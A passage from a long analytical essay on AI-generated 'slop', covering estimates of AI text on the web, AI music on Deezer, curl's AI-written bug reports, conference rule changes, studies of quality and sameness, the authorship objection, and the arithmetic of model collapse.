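Pew's 10% is low partly because many of the pages are older than ChatGPT. The two Pew figures would be consistent if the dated pages were typical, nearly all the AI text was on pages published since ChatGPT's release, and those pages made up about a quarter of the archive. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that they are not a random selection. A separate study of the Internet Archive also found 35%.

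The gap between Pew's 35% and Graphite's 50% comes mostly from timing. Pew's figure covers everything dated since November 2022, including the months when few people used ChatGPT, whereas Graphite's covers a single quarter. According to Graphite, the AI share of new articles reached 36% after one year and 48% after two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If growth was steady within each year and the number of new articles stayed constant, the average up to March 2026, weighted by months, would be (12 × 18% + 12 × 42% + 16 × 50%) / 40, or 38%, which is close to Pew's 35%. The remaining difference could easily come from the kinds of page each group counted. Articles are often written to attract search traffic, and AI writing is most common where text earns money. Pew found it on around 10% of .com pages in 2026 but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

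The thresholds don't explain the gap, since Pew's lower one for counting a page as AI should have made its figure higher. They do matter for an estimate Madler cites from the software company Ahrefs, that about three-quarters of newly crawled pages involve some AI. That estimate would include a page that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. Madler also cites academic studies that found AI text in about 9% of new American newspaper articles and up to 24% of company press releases.

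Detectors make too few mistakes on ordinary text to change these results much. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must have been false alarms. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no AI pages, the true share in July 2026 was about 9%. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles published before ChatGPT. They also missed fewer than 2% of the 6,000 articles that Graphite generated to test them.

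Detectors are much less reliable on single pages. Pew's team also ran 62,370 pages through a second, commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them and disagreed on roughly 2,500. Because most pages are human-written, the detectors would agree on about 90% even if they labelled pages at random in the same proportions. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a count of the whole web, but not when someone accuses a student or freelancer on the basis of one text.

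Rewording is a bigger problem for detectors. Madler describes free tools that reword AI text to disguise it, and cites one test in which detectors' accuracy on paraphrased AI text fell as low as 26%. Graphite tested its detectors only on unedited AI articles, so it may have missed reworded ones, and the true share of AI articles may be above half.

This also makes it harder to know why the share stopped growing. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because AI articles do badly in search results, but some publishers may have learned to disguise them. Pew's share for .com pages has kept rising, from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. It would rise even if AI's share of new pages stayed the same, because new pages keep joining an archive full of old ones, but the rise has also sped up. This may mean that AI writing is still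 spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions, though the mix of pages in the archive also varies.

### How much of it anyone reads or hears

People read and hear much less AI content than upload figures suggest. The French music-streaming company Deezer reported in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) that it was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, up from 10,000 in January 2025. AI tracks briefly made up more than half of daily uploads in June, and by July Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day.

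Yet these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer judged 85% of those plays in 2025 to be fraudulent. If the same proportion holds, genuine plays of AI music make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Most AI tracks on Deezer are never played. For music at least, this fits the fraud explanation much better than the argument by Kommers and colleagues that slop serves an unmet demand.

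But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people mostly hear them only if they look for them. New tracks also compete with decades of older recordings, and many songs by humans have hardly any listeners either. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded on the same day and recommended equally often. Deezer also sells its detection software to other music companies, so it has an interest in presenting AI uploads as a problem that detection can solve.

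Deezer also says that 97% of people in a survey could not tell AI music from human music after hearing two AI songs and one real one. The 3% who succeeded are fewer than the one in eight who would label all three songs correctly by tossing a coin for each. This makes the result hard to interpret, but it gives no reason to think that listeners avoid AI songs because they recognise them.

The pattern for text is similar. A separate Graphite study, which The Star described in *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), found that humans had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Filtering by search engines and streaming services therefore protects most of the public from most slop, but it doesn't protect people who have promised to read everything they receive.

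### The arithmetic of checking

If a software team receives 100 reports of security flaws and each takes 30 minutes to check, the team spends 50 hours checking them. It finds five real flaws if 5% of the reports are valid, which is 10 hours of checking per flaw, and 50 if half are valid, which is one hour per flaw. In general, the average time needed to find a valid report is the time each check takes divided by the share of reports that are valid.

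Stenberg's project, curl, has experienced both situations. Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and perhaps 30 billion copies are installed in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In 2019 the project began paying rewards, called bounties, to people who found security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, as Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). But about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be valid. Some described crashes that had never happened in functions that did not exist. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, and some of these volunteers had only about three hours a week for curl.

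Bounties had worked because finding a flaw was hard. The average reward was about $1,100. If an honest search takes 20 hours and the searcher values her time at $30 an hour, it is worth her while only if she has at least a 54% chance of being paid. Somebody who spends a dollar's worth of effort on asking a chatbot for a flaw breaks even with a chance of one in 1,100. If everyone reported at those odds, curl's team would spend at least 1,650 hours on each genuine flaw. (The searcher's hours and both people's costs are invented.)

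Stenberg tried several deterrents, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He also considered a fee that curl would refund for good reports, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to anyone. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar deterrent for bulk email in 1992. Computers would have to do a small calculation for every email they sent, which would hardly affect ordinary users but would take bulk senders a lot of computing time.

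In February 2026 curl stopped paying bounties. By the time Stenberg wrote *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) in April, the slop had almost disappeared, and 15% to 16% of reports were valid. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models were probably the main reason, since developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told him they were seeing the same trend.

The improvement did not reduce the work. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending nearly all his time on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The table uses 1.5 person-hours per report, the lowest figure that fits Stenberg's 2025 description.

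| | Reports | Share valid | Total checking time | Time per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, mid-2025 | 2 | 5% | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| One week, spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 10.5 hours | 10 hours |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 67.5 hours | 13.5 hours |

By spring 2026, each genuine flaw took a third as much work to find, but the team's total work had more than tripled. The figures in the later rows are probably too low, because good reports take longer to assess than made-up ones, which are often quick to dismiss. Stenberg put the time at "hours to days" per issue in slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), and noted that better reports take longer.

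Anthropic uses AI to check important open-source software for flaws when the developers ask it to. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and found that three were not bugs at all. The fix proposed for the last one would have created the weakness it was meant to remove. Although 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, few of these problems had ever affected a user. The reports were also far too long, a fault Stenberg finds in nearly all AI-written reports.

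Many opponents of AI tell Stenberg to ignore such reports. He refuses because some of the flaws are real and put users at risk no matter who finds them, and attackers can run the same tools. In October, after a week with about ten new reports a day, his team decided to share the work. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that people should post less serious flaws publicly, where anyone could help assess and fix them. The early results were encouraging. According to his weekly notes for 21 November 2026, a record of more than 200 people had contributed code that year, many of them using AI. None of that week's eight reports described a real vulnerability, but volunteers were taking on many of the ordinary bugs.

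### Offices and Wikipedia

In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab wrote in *Harvard Business Review* about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct it, complete it or work out what it means. The sender saves time by passing the thinking on to a colleague, who can hardly refuse to read it. In their survey of 1,150 American office workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

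The survey shows that many people recognise the experience, but its figures for the cost are unreliable. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and remember how long they had spent on the result. They may have blamed AI for bad work that the colleague would have done anyway, and the survey had no figure from before ChatGPT. It also didn't subtract the time that senders saved or count the AI-assisted work that nobody noticed because it was good.

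The estimates are also hard to reconcile. People who had received workslop said it made up about 15% of the work they received. But at ordinary office pay, $186 a month covers only about two cases of two hours each, which would mean they received only about 13 pieces of work a month. BetterUp sells training and coaching to employers, so it benefits if they think they have a workslop problem.

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid volunteers who check other people's writing. Madler cites a 2024 study by Creston Brooks and colleagues that found signs of AI in more than 5% of new English-language articles. The researchers set their detectors to wrongly flag about 1% of older articles, so false positives can't explain the whole result. The flagged articles tended to have fewer references and often promoted something. The share is much smaller than Graphite's figure for the wider web, perhaps because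 Wikipedia doesn't pay anyone for views and its editors remove a lot of bad material.

Checking an encyclopedia article is slow because a false statement can come with a reference that looks normal. An editor has to look for the book or paper, and if AI invented it, she may search for some time before concluding that it does not exist. Removing an article also usually takes a week of public discussion. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors made removal faster for obvious cases. An administrator may now immediately delete a page with signs that nobody reviewed the AI's output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or citations of works that do not exist. These signs are quick to spot, but the rule mainly catches people careless enough to leave them in.

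### Correct work that its authors cannot explain

Accuracy alone can't solve the problem of checking. If all 100 reports in the earlier example were valid, the team would still spend 50 hours reading them, or 30 minutes per valid report. The time per valid report could fall further only if checking became faster.

AI has made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. Even if such a paper was correct, the 99-member committee feared that its author would give a talk and be unable to answer basic questions. The committee also expected more papers overall, including more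 mediocre ones. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665.

Under the new rules, each person can be an author of at most five submissions. STOC's call for papers no longer allows anonymous submissions and requires authors to post their papers publicly before the deadline. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk about each paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen and present the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

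The talk resembles the refundable fee that Stenberg considered, except that it requires authors to understand their work rather than pay money. An author who understands why her proof works can record a talk in an afternoon, but one who doesn't would first have to learn it. The test is imperfect because an author can read out a script that AI wrote, and viewers can't question a recording. The committee calls the rules experiments. Submissions still doubled, though they might have risen more without the rules.

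Curl has had the same problem with code. In his weekly notes for 24 October 2026, Stenberg complained about contributors who answer questions by pasting in long AI-generated explanations. He suspects some do this because they don't understand the changes their AI agents made. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Even if a change works, somebody will have to maintain it, so if the contributor can't explain it, a reviewer has to work it out.

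AI can take over some of the checking. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at the major theory conferences, but that AI can also make reviewing faster and better. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, will give every submission in 2027 an AI-generated review that looks for factual errors. STOC lets its reviewers use AI too, and curl uses it to review code. If checking for errors comes to take as little effort as writing, the imbalance Brandolini joked about could disappear for questions with a definite answer, though people would still have to decide which of 1,665 correct papers to accept.

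A correct result is useful even if its author can't explain it. Fixing a flaw in curl protects its users no matter how somebody found the flaw, and other researchers can build on a theorem once they know it is true. They can also ask an AI to explain the proof, perhaps more patiently than its author would. But STOC also exists so that researchers can meet and learn from one another, and a speaker who only submitted the proof has little to teach the audience.

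## Whether AI-generated content is worse or more alike

People who complain about AI-generated content may mean that it is wrong, that it is badly made, that it all sounds the same or that no person means what it says. Each complaint needs its own evidence. Fact-checkers can test whether statements are true, and readers who don't know who wrote a text can judge how well it is made. Sameness can only be shown by comparing many texts. The complaint that no person means what a text says has little to do with quality, since it would apply even to a flawless text.

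### What editors mark as slop

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, broke quality down into faults that a reader can point to. They asked 19 people who worked in fields such as writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text slop, and sorted the answers into seven faults:

- **Usefulness:** the text says little for its length, or strays from the subject.
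- **Information:** it contains errors, or is biased.
- **Style:** it repeats itself or follows a template, hangs together badly, or has the wrong tone.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some by people and some by AI, and short answers to search queries. They decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faults they saw.

The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. The three pairs of editors had kappa scores of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much more on where the problems were, since 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. Texts with more highlighted faults were also more likely to be called slop. The editors seem to have noticed similar faults but differed on how many made a text slop, so any count of slop may depend heavily on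 who judges the texts.

Errors and poor structure best predicted the label for search answers, while in news the editors objected more to padding, irrelevance and tone.

Shaib and colleagues gave the editors' guide to three AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked them to identify slop. The editors had labelled about a third of the texts as slop, but the models labelled only 3% to 8%. GPT-5 identified 12% of the texts that the editors had labelled. Shaib and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models treated good and poor edits as equally acceptable, which suggests that models have learned to recognise competent prose better than prose worth reading. However, the editors disagreed with one another, which limited how well any person or model could agree with them.

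GPT-5's results were about as accurate as random picks even when it searched for one fault at a time, which made it look better. It flagged 80% of the news articles, and editors had found faults in 81% of those, compared with 82% of all the articles. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they would still need a clearer standard to meet.

### Six beliefs about the web

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six common beliefs about how AI writing affects the web as a whole. They used 33 monthly samples of pages published between August 2022 and May 2025, taken from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. They took at most one page per site each month and kept only English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words. According to their detector, about 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated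 or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from none before ChatGPT.

The researchers chose a measure for each belief, calculated it for every month and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. They also surveyed roughly 300 American adults on whether they agreed with each belief.

| Belief about AI text | Share who agreed | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 61% | Similarity of pages in meaning | 0.47 |
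| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 |
| Errors become more common | 75% | Share of factual claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 |
| Pages get longer and say less | 61% | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83% | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 |

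Only the correlations for meaning and tone were statistically significant. Most people therefore believed in four changes that the tests did not detect, including the loss of individual style, the most widely held belief of all. People who seldom used AI, or thought it bad for society, were more likely to agree with the beliefs. (The published shares who agreed, disagreed or were neutral about errors add up to 110%, so the 75% may be wrong.)

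The two positive results also held when the researchers compared AI pages directly with other pages. AI pages scored 0.70 for positive tone, against 0.34 for the rest. They were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning, though pages in both groups varied widely. On a scale where identical pages score 1 and unrelated pages about 0, the average pair of AI pages scored 0.070 and the average pair of other pages 0.053.

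A correlation across months is weak evidence that AI caused a change. The share of AI text rose through most of the period, so it will correlate with anything else that drifted in one direction, such as the kinds of sites the Internet Archive saved. The comparison between AI pages and other pages avoids this problem, but Pew Research Center found much more AI writing on commercial sites than on university and government ones. Commercial pages are cheerful and resemble one another no matter who writes them, so part of the difference may come from who uses AI.

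The method is just as weak at showing that nothing changed. With 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The result for style, 0.24, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to above 0.5, and a correlation at the top of that range would be as strong as the one for meaning. Three-letter sequences are also a crude measure of style, since two writers with very different voices use mostly the same common words. Compression detects repetition, so it can miss fluent paragraphs that lack substance but don't repeat themselves.

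The accuracy test was the least able to detect an effect. Fifty people each checked up to five claims from each of five articles, for a total of at most 1,250 checks, or about 38 a month. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of claims on human pages and 8% of those on AI pages are false. As AI text grew from nothing to 35% of pages, the overall error rate would rise by only about one percentage point. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about 3.5 points. AI pages could therefore be 60% more error-prone than human pages, and this test would probably miss it. A better test would compare many claims from AI and human pages on the same subjects in the same month.

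### Poems, stories, songs and pictures

People often prefer AI's work in blind comparisons, especially if they have no training in the art. Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) used poems that ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, had written in the style of poets such as Chaucer, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet. They correctly judged whether a poem was by a person or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they tended to take the AI poems for human ones.

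In a second experiment, people who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the AI ones higher than the human ones. Porter and Machery think that non-expert readers liked the AI poems because they were simple, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He and the readers could both be right, since a banal poem is easy to enjoy on a quick first reading.

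For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by each author. They also further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one model per author. The 28 writers, serving as experts, and a separate group of 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

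| How often readers chose the AI passage | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Models trained on the author, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Models trained on the author, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

(The figures for prompted models are worked out from the published odds ratios.)

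The experts' dislike of the prompted passages, which clichés partly explain, supports the complaint about craft. But further training reversed the experts' preference, so the weakness came from how the companies had trained these chatbots, not from a limit of the technology. The training and the raw text for a whole novel cost a median of $81 per author, though somebody would still have to turn that text into a book. A detector that caught 97% of the prompted passages caught only 3% of those from the specially trained models.

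The test covered only part of what a novelist does. The instructions described the events of a passage by the real author, so neither the hired writers nor the models had to invent them. The writers were also paid $75 a passage to imitate somebody else's voice, and might have written better in their own. General readers barely agreed on which passage was better written (a kappa of about 0.1), so their preference for AI was slight. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a similar result from a New York Times quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. FlowingData (2026) objects that short passages like these don't require a writer to stay coherent for long.

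The evidence on music is much thinner. In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, 32 listeners rated human music more highly than pieces by Jukebox, an early OpenAI model, and recognised who had made each piece about two-thirds of the time. Deezer's more recent survey suggests that listeners can no longer recognise AI songs, but it didn't report whether they preferred AI or human songs. For pictures, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* reports that people couldn't tell AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more. The researchers chose the human images themselves, so this may not hold for human art in general.

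### What a label changes

Readers like the same text less if they think AI wrote it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Participants read creative writing, all by ChatGPT, and the researchers varied only what they said about the author. Telling people AI was involved lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. The drop persisted when the researchers changed the story's perspective, made the AI seem more human or described the work as a collaboration.

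Porter and Machery found the same with poems. Nature Asia reports that people who were told a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of 14 qualities than people who were told a human wrote it, regardless of who actually wrote it.

Raj told PsyPost that the experiments did not measure the quality of AI writing, since the text was always the same. They do show that blind tests leave out something readers care about. Raj and his colleagues traced the lower ratings mainly to readers' sense that AI writing was less authentic. Although one can call this prejudice, since the text hadn't changed, people also pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy, and most would think less of a love letter if they learned that the sender had hired someone to write it.

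The penalty gives sellers a reason to hide their use of AI. Publishers who label a story as AI-written lose some of their readers' goodwill, which they could keep by staying quiet if nobody can tell. The makers of cut-up stockings profited in the same way. The experiments ended in June 2024, and readers may mind AI writing less as it becomes more common.

### Better one by one, more alike together

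AI can improve individual stories while making a collection of them less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI. Stories by people who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people without AI. The usefulness score included factors such as a publisher's likely interest. Less creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

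The researchers also used software to measure how closely each story resembled the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories by people without AI. Stories by people with access to AI were also more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stuck to the starting point they were given.

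Doshi and Hauser compare writers' use of AI to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking AI for an idea, but because everyone asks the same model, readers get a narrower choice of stories. An editor who needs one story would do well to pick an AI-assisted one, but might notice the same plot in several if choosing twenty for an anthology.

Several other studies point the same way:

- Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies. AI on its own was about as creative as people. People who used AI were more creative than those who did not, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less varied by 0.86. The last figure is large but rests on only six comparisons.
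- *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes work by Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.
- Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write one story alone and then another with ChatGPT 3.5. Stories were most alike when the AI did everything and students could only accept or reject its work. These stories were also less interesting than the ones the same students had written alone.

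The effect isn't universal, since Contractor and Reyes found that students' essays grew no more alike when they could use ChatGPT.

The effect of AI on writing seems to depend heavily on how people use it. Hosanagar and Ahn found that students who worked out their own plots before the AI wrote the text avoided the clearest losses and took no longer overall. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment using ideas from ten different AI characters. Its results suggest that stories converge because everybody gets ideas from the same model in the same way. This is encouraging for designers of writing tools, but most people use chatbots with their default settings.

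A bolder claim is that different companies' models have converged on the same ideas, so switching between them doesn't produce more varied content. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many rarer images also appeared, such as a train, a glacier and a candle. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. The study corrects the earlier description but does less to ease the worry, because four answers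 in five still used the same image.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Any two answers to the same question share a subject and a format. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as alike if they scored above 0.8 for similarity, and answers to unrelated questions scored far lower. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with clearly different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Answers to the same question in the original study did so two or three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody in either study asked people for a metaphor about time, and many people would probably also have chosen a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing only the prompt, which Jiang and colleagues had doubted would be enough.

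### Whether AI can produce only mediocre work

Critics often infer from this sameness that AI's work must be mediocre. They argue that a language model learns which words are likely to follow others, so it produces likely text, which is ordinary. The *n+1* editors' view that AI recombines what people have already written leads to a similar conclusion. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues more carefully that models can produce accurate and effective ideas that are still too uniform.

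AI outputs can be alike without being mediocre. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas for new products for college students with ideas from students in a design course. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10%, but they were less varied as a set, and customers found them slightly less novel. Newer models produced more varied ideas, and combining several companies' models or giving each request a different character or constraint brought the variety almost to the human level. Saying that one would buy a product is much easier than buying it, but the result is the opposite of what the mediocrity argument predicts.

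The charge of mediocrity is harder to apply to mathematical proofs, because a proof that solves an important open problem can't be mediocre in the sense critics mean. The organisers of STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, changed their rules partly because AI had made it much easier to write papers that advance or even solve such problems. Feige finds that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the papers at the field's major conferences.

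The claim that AI can produce only mediocre work is therefore false, but a critic can still argue that AI writes mediocre fiction. Experts rejected the prompted passages, which supports this narrower view for the models of 2024, and nobody has shown in a blind test that AI can write a great novel.

The same systems can solve open problems and fill the web with slop, partly because a mathematician can tell whether a proof works. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Someone who accepts the first answer will almost always get a wrong one, while someone who makes 500 attempts and checks them all has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The model is equally capable in both cases, and the second person succeeds because she can recognise a good answer and is willing to make and check many attempts.

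People who produce slop usually don't generate many drafts and pick the best. A website owner who publishes 10,000 articles for search traffic only needs pages good enough to attract clicks, so there's no reason to make 500 drafts of each. Picking the best draft would also be hard, because prose can't be checked the way a proof can and general readers agree little on which passage is better written. A stronger model will improve the first draft and remove many visible faults, but it will also let more people publish passable work on subjects they know nothing about. The quality of the typical page depends on how much care people take and what they are paid for, so a model's best work is a poor guide to it.

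### The argument from authorship

Some critics would object to AI writing even if it were accurate, well made and varied, because they see writing as something one person says to another. When a friend writes that she is sorry about a death, the letter matters because she is sorry and took the trouble to say so. A chatbot could produce the same words, but nobody would have meant them. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the related argument that a language model has no intention to communicate, and that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to texts written by people.

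In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), the philosopher Denis Dutton made a similar argument about art. He argued that a work of art is also a performance, and that we admire it partly for what the artist achieved. A forgery can look as good as the original and still deceive us about who achieved what. On this view, readers who lower their rating of a story after learning that AI wrote it aren't misjudging its quality, because they have found out that the achievement they admired did not take place or was somebody else's.

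Defenders can reply that people have always put their names to words they did not choose. Politicians read out speeches by their staff, and mourners sign printed cards. On this view, the sender only has to stand by the words. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI can help people who aren't fluent in a language take part in online discussions. If an immigrant tells a chatbot what she wants to say to her landlord, then reads the letter and agrees with it, she means what she sends. This is a good defence of people who start with something to say, but it doesn't cover the owner of 10,000 articles that nobody has read.

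The argument also applies to some kinds of text far more than others. People read a washing-machine manual for its instructions rather than its author's feelings, and a correct repair to curl protects users whether or not anybody meant anything by it. In memoirs, testimony, apologies and product reviews, the reader relies on a person having had the experience described. An AI-generated restaurant review misleads by implying that somebody ate there, even if it describes the food accurately.

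Improving the models doesn't resolve this objection and may make the problem worse. As AI text gets harder to recognise, readers can no longer judge from the words whether a person meant them. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that people may come to discount everything they read online. Writers who never use AI would then lose readers' trust too.

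## Whether AI trained on AI-generated content gets worse

AI companies collect much of their training text from the web, where more than a third of pages dated since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI writing. Some critics predict that training AI on its own output will ruin it. Jathan Sadowski, one of the writers who have taken up the Luddite name, called this "Habsburg AI" in February 2023. Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* (2026) reprints his tweet, which describes a system trained so heavily on other models' output that it becomes "an inbred mutant". The name refers to the Spanish Habsburgs, who married close relatives for generations to keep their lands together and whose line died out in 1700. In 2024 Sadowski told the news agency AFP that the term had "aged very well", according to The Jordan Times' *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?* (2024).

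Researchers call the decline of models trained on AI-generated content model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues describe two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

### How rare cases disappear

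Suppose a model learns how often each word occurs in a million words of human text, then generates a million words of its own. A second model learns only from those, a third learns only from the second's output, and so on. A word that appears only once in the human text may, by chance, not appear in the first model's output. The second model then can't learn it, so neither the second model nor any later one can generate it.

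Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. In a large body of text, a word that first occurs *m* times survives *k* rounds with a probability of about 1 − e^(−*mg*), where *g* is a little under 2/*k*. The formula gives these chances:

| Times the word occurs in the human text | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
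|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | 97% | 32% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Real language models learn patterns rather than word counts, which adds two more sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent everything in its data, and its training method may favour some patterns over others. The next model, trained on this model's output, learns these errors and adds its own.

### The bell curve

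The same loss is simple to calculate for a bell curve. Suppose that men's heights follow one, and that a model estimates its centre and variance (the average squared distance from the centre) from the heights of *n* men. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes those heights most probable. The centre of that curve is the men's average height, and its variance is the average squared distance of their heights from that average.

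On average, this variance comes out slightly too small, because the men's heights lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. The expected shortfall is exactly 1/*n* of the true variance. The model then draws *n* new heights from its curve, the next model fits a curve to those, and the shortfall recurs. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* times the original. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over those 100 rounds, the curve's centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

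Most runs keep less variance than the average, which a few high runs pull up. The median run keeps only about 13% of its variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the shortfall and keeps the average variance at 100%, but the median run still falls to about 36%. Random ups and downs gradually reduce the variance because a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually reaches zero even with the correction.

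But this can take a very long time. With a million heights per round, the expected variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow in these simple cases if the models make nearly the best possible use of large samples, which real language models may not do.

### Church towers and jackrabbits

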